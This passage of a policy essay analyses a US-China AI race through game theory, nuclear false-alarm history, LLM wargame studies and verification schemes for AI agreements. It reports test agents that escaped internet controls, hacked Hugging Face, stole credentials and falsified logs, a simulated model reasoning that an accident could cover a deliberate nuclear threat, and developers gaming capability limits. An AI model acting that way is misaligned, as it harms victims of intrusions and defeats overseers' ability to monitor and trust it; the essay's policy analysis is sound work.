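Elections shorten the time over which a leader judges a policy. Consider a president who values the next two-month round at 95% of the current one but cares about nothing that happens after leaving office. If the president has a one in twelve chance of leaving in each round, which means an average of two more years in power, the discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.87. In the earlier repeated-game example, a discount factor of 0.87 was enough to sustain a pause if the rival took three rounds to respond to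 cheating, but not if it took six.

But voters can push in the other direction. Most Americans in the polls cited earlier thought AI was advancing too quickly, so a president might gain votes by slowing it down. China's leaders don't face competitive elections and can plan further ahead, but they depend on officials who may prefer not to report bad news.

### False beliefs and false alarms

Some officials gain when their government overestimates a threat. In the late 1950s, US Air Force intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, while the Army and Navy made lower estimates. The Air Force stood to receive most of the money for an American response. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such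 missiles, but Kennedy still went ahead with a large build-up.

Even a small exaggeration can change the decision. In the example with a 40% threshold, suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance that China would keep a pause, but each office that handles the estimate lowers it slightly. If the president is told 35%, building looks better than pausing. This can happen without anyone lying, because each official may sincerely think it safer to assume the worst. Alarm about AI itself may also serve companies' interests, if David Sacks is right about their motives.

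Machines can also mislead a government. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in a bunker outside Moscow, watching for American missiles through the Soviet Union's Oko satellites. The system reported one launch, then four more. Relations with Washington were already tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, as RFE/RL recounts. Petrov had minutes to either report a false alarm or pass the warning to his superiors, who would decide whether to strike back.

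Petrov reported a false alarm, mainly because he expected the United States to begin a war with enough missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground-based radar showed nothing unusual when the missiles should have come into view. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), which draws on press reports, says the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a launch. Petrov received no praise, and his base shared the blame for the faulty system.

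Petrov's main argument came from deterrence theory. He asked what a rational enemy would do and saw that the attack on his screen didn't match. This is good evidence that expecting the other side to be rational can prevent a war. But the argument worked because the false alarm happened to show five missiles. If it had shown 500, the same reasoning would have supported believing it.

Even if Petrov had passed the warning on, his superiors might have waited for the radar too. In November 1979, American officers received a warning of a massive attack because test data had got into their live computers, and they found the error by checking other sensors. A government trying to judge whether a rival was about to achieve superintelligence might have no second source to check.

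### What 77 years without nuclear war prove

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. In the 77 years since, no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. That is reassuring, but at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with any yearly risk up to about 3.8%. This assumes that the risk, r, was the same every year and that each year was independent of the others. The chance of 77 years without such a war is then (1 − r)^77, which falls to 5% when r is about 3.8%.

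| Risk of nuclear war per year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 2% |
| 1% | 46% | 18% |
| 2% | 21% | 33% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 54% |

The absence of nuclear war so far is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should therefore still give the 1% risk a probability of about one third. A yearly risk of 1% would make a nuclear war more likely than not within 70 years.

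A constant yearly risk is unrealistic, because most of the danger probably fell in a few crises. If there were ten equally dangerous crises, getting through all of them without a nuclear war is compatible with a risk of up to 26% in each. The record is also subject to survivorship bias. Payne (2026) mentions this when discussing the taboo on nuclear weapons in *AI Arms and Influence*, since historians can only study crises that ended without nuclear use. If a nuclear war had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to include it in the statistics.

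The case that deterrence worked has to rest on what leaders did as well as on how many years have passed, and what they did supports it strongly. In 1962, Kennedy rejected his military chiefs' advice to bomb Cuba, and Khrushchev withdrew his missiles in return for a promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both feared nuclear war and changed their behaviour because of it. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, as did India and Pakistan in Kashmir in 1999, and each pair of nuclear powers kept the fighting limited. Great powers had fought one another repeatedly before 1945, so something seems to have made them more careful.

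Those who credit luck point out that Arkhipov was on B-59 by coincidence and that Petrov's satellite happened to report a small attack. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war. If ten such incidents each had an independent 5% chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war was 40%. But all the incidents ended safely, some because somebody had designed a check that worked.

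The two explanations are compatible because they largely concern different dangers. Fear of retaliation is a good explanation of why no leader ordered a first strike, but it doesn't explain why a tired captain or a faulty satellite didn't start a war that no leader wanted. If the United States and China show rational restraint over AI, they too may avoid a deliberate attack but remain exposed to accidents.

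### AI advice in a crisis

Savitsky and Petrov both had little time. AI might help officials in their position sort through evidence faster, but it might also push them towards war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans.

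Early experiments were discouraging. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had each of five language models run simulated worlds of eight nations for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated, often suddenly. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models, but experiments with newer ones have not settled whether language models tend to escalate.

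Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted their rival's move and announced what they intended to do. They then privately chose their actions, which could differ from what they had announced, and moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

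At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, and in two other games a random accident turned a smaller nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight available concessions.

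GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. In one of these, Gemini had learned over 18 turns that GPT-5.2 usually did less than it threatened, so it expected a conventional attack when GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. As in the theory of repeated games, GPT-5.2 stopped showing restraint when it knew which round would be the last.

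The rules of Payne's simulation encouraged escalation because the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. The models also had none of a human leader's reasons to be afraid. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Because the deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other details.

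Other experiments confirm that the same model can look reckless or cautious depending on the set-up. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models for a single decision in what the prompt presented as an academic game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, retaliation was impossible, and launching guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in every English-language run, even when its side was already winning. Yet when Jensen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and seven other models realistic crises written by experts, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time.

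Jensen and colleagues' experiment was by far the largest, with 151 scenarios and about 380,000 answers. The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but they recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers about crises. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference could be sensible, because the two countries have different strategies. The experiment had no human answers to compare it with.

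The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same question about a crisis five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who consults such a model once may not realise that a second attempt could produce different advice. A rival would find it even harder to predict what advice the official will get.

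On arms control, the models' advice varied widely. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT cooperated in more than half of their answers. These figures may overstate how opposed the models were to agreements. In a smaller test, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject both options and suggest something else. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which is much the same as the conditional restraint that the Stag Hunt supports.

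There is some evidence that users can make models more restrained. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small model with little safety training to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment. When they told the model to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and nuclear actions fell from about six across ten simulations to none. Making the model's answers less random also lowered the score, by up to 48%.

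Touchent also found that language can affect whether a model launches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs when its side was already winning, but in none of the Japanese ones. Given an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

These results show that users can make some models less aggressive, but users who wanted aggressive advice could presumably get it too. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the more restrained nations achieved their aims. The most peaceful adviser is not always the safest, since restraint without a credible threat invited attack in Payne's open-ended games.

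None of these experiments tested what a human official would do after hearing a model's advice. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. But a cautious official might ignore a model's bad advice, and good advice might calm a frightened official. Without tests of teams of officials and models under realistic pressure, it is hard to say whether AI would give leaders more time to think or more reasons to act quickly.

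### Actions nobody ordered

An AI system may also act without anybody's approval. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, trying to find a way past a common hacking test.

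This looked like an attack to the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intruder that stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but not which model was behind it, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

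Both companies were American, and investigators and lawyers handled the matter rather than the military. If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory instead, Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated agents, stolen credentials and false logs, all traceable to a company with an American military contract. Few would have guessed that the agents were trying to pass a test. This kind of mistake is already possible across borders, since Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

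Suppose Beijing thought at first that deliberate sabotage was twice as likely as an accident. An American statement that nobody had ordered the attack would barely change its mind, because Washington would say the same thing in either case. Internal records that were four times as likely to exist after an accident as after sabotage would lower Beijing's estimate of the probability of sabotage from 67% to 33%. But OpenAI might not want to show such records to a rival government, and Beijing might still suspect a forgery.

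Threats of sabotage make this problem worse. Under MAIM, each government would already be watching for an unexplained intrusion into a laboratory. A state could also disguise real sabotage as an accident. Something similar happened in Payne's simulation. An accident could make a model's action more forceful than intended, and only that model knew it was an accident. Claude reasoned that one of its own accidents might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

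The incident also showed how closely the two countries' AI industries depend on each other. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. The company instead used the openly available Chinese model GLM-5.2. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes the irony that an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese one had helped to defend it. Shared tools give each side some interest in the other's safety, but they also make attacks harder to attribute, since attackers in any country can use the same models.

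Accidents are especially dangerous to a pause enforced by grim trigger, because a single mistaken accusation ends it for good. If there is a 2% chance per round that an accident looks like cheating, such a pause lasts 50 rounds on average, or just over eight years with two-month rounds. The states could instead respond only after signs of cheating in two successive rounds. If accidents were independent, the pause would then almost never collapse by mistake.

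But forgiveness also gives a real cheat more time. In the earlier example, an extra round before punishment raises the required discount factor from 0.79 to 0.84, or from 0.88 to 0.93 if there is also a 10% chance of breakout per round. If a state could explain an accident quickly and believably, its rival could avoid punishing it by mistake without waiting another round. This is one reason for the channel on AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September.

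## What verification would have to detect

An explanation of an accident or a promise to pause is believable only if the other side can check it. How good this verification has to be depends on which game the two sides are playing.

### Reassurance and punishment

In a Stag Hunt, verification only has to make each side confident enough to pause. In Papenhausen's model, with V at 10, D at 100 and a 20% risk of catastrophe, a state has to be at least 40% confident that its rival will pause. Suppose it starts out 30% confident. If inspections catch 90% of secret projects and wrongly flag 10% of honest states, a clean result raises its confidence to 79%. If the state instead put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, it would need to be 90% confident, so inspections would have to catch about 96% of secret projects.

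In a Prisoner's Dilemma, even a state that trusts its rival gains by building, so verification must also trigger a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating and arrives before the cheating state has won. At a 5% risk, secret building is worth 4.5. If discovery leads the rival to build as well, and in time to compete on equal terms, the cheating state ends up with −5, so it no longer gains on average from cheating once the chance of discovery reaches 47%. If discovery instead ends the project and brings a fine, a fine of 0.5 is enough when the chance of discovery is 90%, but it must be 40.5 when the chance is 10%.

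States have differed in how much checking they demand. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments didn't agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government that thinks superintelligence would be decisive will want at least as much checking as it wanted for chemical weapons. One that doubts this might accept a loosely verified pause, but could want to leave if it changed its mind.

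### Declared and undeclared computing

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to establish two things. The first is that declared uses of computing power obey the rules, meaning that the developer made its models in the way it says and that the models have the properties the agreement requires. The second is that there are no undeclared uses, meaning that known data centres are not doing undeclared work and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

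A cheater will choose the least closely watched route. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden projects, the chance of catching a determined cheater is about 30%. Hidden sites are also the harder problem in principle, because finding one proves a violation, but no number of clean inspections can prove that none exists.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, arguing that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of a country's ordinary economy, and that verification has historically succeeded under these conditions. Those conditions may hold for a secret government project, but not for the American companies at the frontier in 2026, which sell their models to the public. An inspector who found a very large training run at one of them would still have to find out what the run was producing.

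Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking anything much smaller would mean intruding on ordinary computing. Harack and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency and that better algorithms will get much more out of each chip. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres too.

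Recent figures suggest the threshold could matter soon. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on data from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. If a chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a run of 10²⁶ keeps about 13,000 chips busy for three months, well within the scope of Baker and colleagues' proposals. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, about 1,300 chips would be enough, and a site of that size would be much easier to hide.

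### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in principle check both declared and undeclared computing, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | A rival may not trust the manufacturer, and older chips may need replacing |
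| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Staff have a protected way to report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
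| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal violations | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The sensor layer would let inspectors check a data centre without watching everything in it. Suppose the owner declares that the data centre spent a month training a certain model. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of that work on a computer that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared training happened. They then calculate how much computing it should have taken and compare this with the power meter readings. If the declared work explains only 70% of the computing, the owner has to account for the rest. A violation small enough to fall within the margin of error could still go undetected.

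The layers that rely on people could start first because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues agree that measures based on people are quick to set up, but consider them too unreliable to support an agreement alone. A leader who had decided to cheat could tell as few people as possible and choose them for their loyalty.

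In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of concentrated work to design, build and install. New mechanisms inside the chips would take years, because the new chips would have to replace a large share of those in use. Compliance with detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify after five years. If METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is typical, AI now progresses as much in five years as it previously did in ten, so it matters a great deal when this work begins. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support international work on the necessary tools (quoted in tomsmilton, *The UK's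 next AI bet should be AI verification*).

Secrecy is the main political obstacle. An inspection thorough enough to prove compliance might also expose a company's algorithms or a government's military plans. Harack and colleagues propose to avoid this with cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that fix the contents of a file without revealing them. Their scheme has four steps:

- Hardware in the inspected data centre produces commitments to the code, data and models in use.
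- The owner later brings the actual files to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together.
- The commitments show whether these are the same files.
- The other side's tests run on the files, and only the results leave the building.

The tests can stay secret as well, so the owner can't train a model merely to pass them.

Part of this already exists in commercial form. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that several organisations can run code they have all inspected on one another's private data. Such demonstrations use "confidential computing", a family of technologies that comes with Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but doubts that it would withstand a determined attempt to break it by the United States or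 China, the two states that a pause would have to bind.

### Guarantees built into hardware

A more ambitious idea is to attach a small, tamper-proof processor to every advanced AI chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a device that could verify an agreement by proving what its chip had done, and enforce it by stopping the chip from breaking the agreed rules.

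Each side would have to believe that the other had not hidden a weakness in the devices' design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One remedy is to put two processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and to shut the device down if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 10% chance of detecting a batch of 100 compromised devices, a 63% chance with a batch of 1,000, and a 95% chance with a batch of 3,000. Such sampling suits a ban on large training runs, but it offers little protection against the theft of a finished model, because a single compromised device may be enough to steal one.

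Chips made before the scheme began would remain a problem, because a state could stockpile them for a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body keep a register of these chips. As of 2026, only commercial hardware is available, and in April Harack expected a system fit for state secrets to take a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking.

### When the alarm is false

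The earlier calculation about false alarms over a rival's progress also applies to inspections. Suppose 5% of the parties to an agreement cheat in a given year, and a detector catches 90% of cheats but wrongly flags 10% of honest parties. For every 1,000 parties, it will raise 45 real alarms and 95 false ones, so again only about 32% of alarms are real.

Swift punishment would then fall on an innocent party about two times out of three. It would also probably destroy the agreement, because if any alarm ended a pause for good, two honest states would have only a 35% chance of getting through five years. Heavy fines have a similar defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, mutual restraint is worth 5 more than a race, so a fine of 50 with a 10% chance of falling on an honest state would cancel the benefit of the agreement.

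The same detector is much more reliable when it doesn't flag a party than when it does. Of the 860 parties it doesn't flag, only five are cheating. The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common cheating is. If half of all parties cheated, 90% of alarms would be real. Under an agreement that deters nearly everybody, most alarms will therefore be false, and officials who have seen several false alarms might dismiss a real one.

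A sensible response to an alarm is to run a second, independent check. If it is as accurate as the first, it confirms 40 or 41 of the 45 real alarms but only nine or ten of the 95 false ones, so about 81% of confirmed alarms are real. The share of cheats caught falls from 90% to 81%, still far above the 47% that was enough to deter cheating in the earlier example. Like waiting for a second sign of cheating, a second check delays punishment.

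The second check must also be independent of the first. An honest but unusual project, such as a large run of weather simulations, might set off false alarms in both the power meters and the network taps. A surprise inspection or an interview would give inspectors more information than another sensor would. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear inspectors can, so that a state couldn't avoid the second check by blocking it.

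### What a limit could measure

Even perfect inspectors need to know what to look for. A limit on computing power is relatively easy to check, because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. But a fixed limit allows increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR staff member, speaking personally, who for this reason thought perplexity would be a much better measure than computing power alone.

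Perplexity is another way of expressing the pretraining loss described earlier, so a lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI puts the logarithm of perplexity on its own test data at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and the mathematical model's to a choice among 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

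On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up Pachocki's call for shared limits, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits would cap how far AI may exceed human ability, and could change as safeguards improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends basing them on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Before crossing the first limit, a developer would have to show that it could reliably monitor its models' behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Pachocki had named no figure for a first limit and no date.

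Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit, chiefly that reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. The figures that IT之家 reports from the article show how misleading loss can be. The last column of these figures is an Anthropic version of Epoch AI's index of general capability.

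| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. So the limit might make AI harder to control.

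Kaplan's other objection is that the measure is easy to game. This would be a particular problem between rival states, because a limit on ability gives developers a reason to make their models look weaker than they are. A company could add noise to its model's predictions, or report results on a kind of text it handles badly. Pachocki concedes that developers use different test data and that nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity, so a small improvement near that floor could mean a large gain in intelligence. A shared secret test in a neutral data centre would solve the problem of different data, but it wouldn't reveal a better model that a state hadn't declared.

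Kaplan favours a combination of measures over a single limit. Developers would test finished models, including for their ability to evade monitoring, and track how much AI was speeding up research. They would also wait before using a new model internally to build its successor, and admit outside auditors who work on site. Amodei had proposed such auditors in September, with access like that of employees, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures target what makes AI dangerous more directly, but most require far more access than counting chips does. American companies might accept American auditors, but it is hard to imagine Washington letting Chinese auditors work inside Anthropic, or Beijing letting American auditors work inside Chinese companies.

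A limit on computing power is therefore the more practical starting point for a pause between states, provided that the parties lower it as algorithms improve. Measuring perplexity and testing finished models could help them decide how quickly to lower it.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Better information about a rival can also be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could develop AI faster by neglecting safety. They found that the danger rose as the teams learned more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is just behind has more reason to cut corners, because a small gain in speed may decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found more mixed effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Rivals can compete less fiercely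 when they discover that they are far apart, but they compete harder when they discover that they are close.

The model of Roussel and colleagues, described earlier, produces the same contrast. Suppose the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is 4, and the other values are as before. If both states believe that one of them leads by 0.2, both pause. If accurate information then shows them that they are level, their restraint is no longer secure, because they are in a Stag Hunt, in which each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. If they had instead started out believing they were level, learning of a 0.2 gap would have made their restraint secure.

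In a Stag Hunt, verification therefore needs to show a state whether its rival is keeping the agreement, not how close the rival is to a breakthrough. The scheme with a neutral data centre could provide the first without the second, because a test result can show that a model is within the limit without revealing its score. Information about conduct would have helped OpenAI in September. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards.

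Verification would still reveal some sensitive facts. A state considering sabotage could use a register of data centres as a list of targets. A shared limit also gradually lets the other rivals catch up with the leader, who has to stop there. This removes the fear that one side already has a decisive lead, but if the agreement collapsed, the two would resume the race from the same level, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

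## What existing institutions provide and what they lack

Somebody has to employ the inspectors, keep the register of chips and decide what to do about an alarm. Governments already have treaties, agencies and hotlines that do such work for other dangers, and during 2026 the United States and China began to set up arrangements of their own for AI. The earlier models suggest five tests for an institution whose purpose is to support restraint:

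- Membership: it includes every state that could set off a race by building.
- Communication: members can reach one another quickly in a crisis.
- Checking: members can find out whether the others are keeping their word.
- Cost: a member that cheats ends up worse off than if it had complied.
- Revision: members can change the rules as fast as AI changes.

How many of these tests an institution must pass depends on the game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it must be able to check compliance and penalize violations. In a Stag Hunt, membership and communication may be enough if each side already partly believes the other will cooperate.

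### Do institutions change what states do?

The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that selfish states have good reasons to create institutions and obey them. Institutions give members information about who keeps agreements, make later agreements easier to negotiate, and make a state that breaks one promise less trusted in its other dealings. John Mearsheimer disagreed in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), arguing that institutions reflect the balance of power and have little influence of their own. He also argued that states worry about who gains more from cooperation, since a partner may later become an enemy.

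It is hard to tell from the historical record whether treaties change what states do. States often sign treaties that require only what they already intended to do, so even a treaty with perfect compliance may have had no effect.

In Papenhausen's model, whatever the winner gains from a safe victory, the rival loses, which is Mearsheimer's worry in its purest form. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium if the risk of catastrophe is high enough. In that case, an institution that only supplied information could move two states from the bad equilibrium to the good one without changing the balance of power, as Keohane would expect. Information alone could not do this in Deadlock, where an agreement would last only until the stronger party no longer wanted it.

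### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Biden and Xi gave up little when they agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, because neither government had announced any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Compliance would also be hard to check, because the evidence would be software inside a command post. The agreement doesn't cover the early-warning systems and advice that come before the decision. *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, a paper on the security problems of AGI, describes the agreement as modest but a possible foundation for talks about wider mutual restraint.

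The US and Chinese governments discussed AI officially in May 2024 and then not again for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

The new AI dialogue is part of the US-China trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it under the two countries' mechanism for economic consultation, and they held the first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes earlier talks in which the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, with senior officials who worked on AI safety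 and critical technologies. Bessent and He at least meet regularly. But a trade dispute over soybeans or rare earths could now end the AI talks too, and based on the two-month extension that Mint reports, the trade truce runs only until about 10 January 2027.

The September summit added a channel for reporting incidents. The American account calls them "SI incidents", after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI-related incidents". The difference in names is probably harmless, but the White House also left out more important details. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis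 communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention testing methods, the incident channel or military decisions. It includes a plan to build a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase from the May summit. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of that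 summit and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase.

The evidence for the agreement on military decisions is therefore largely Bessent's description. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he told CNBC, in one sentence, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules differ, since a ship's gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile breaks the first but probably not the second. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anybody would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

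Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reports. He may mean that he would accept rules he and Xi made themselves, though he has not proposed any that would slow development. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

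A new American rule limiting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The Taiwanese academic Kuo Yu-jen, quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Beijing simply wanted to keep talking and drag things out. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

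### What a hotline can do without enforcement

War on the Rocks (2026) judges the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. By that standard, the lack of inspectors and penalties is not a failure. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to investigate and help, not to join the war. That message was useful whether or not the Soviet leaders liked American policy.

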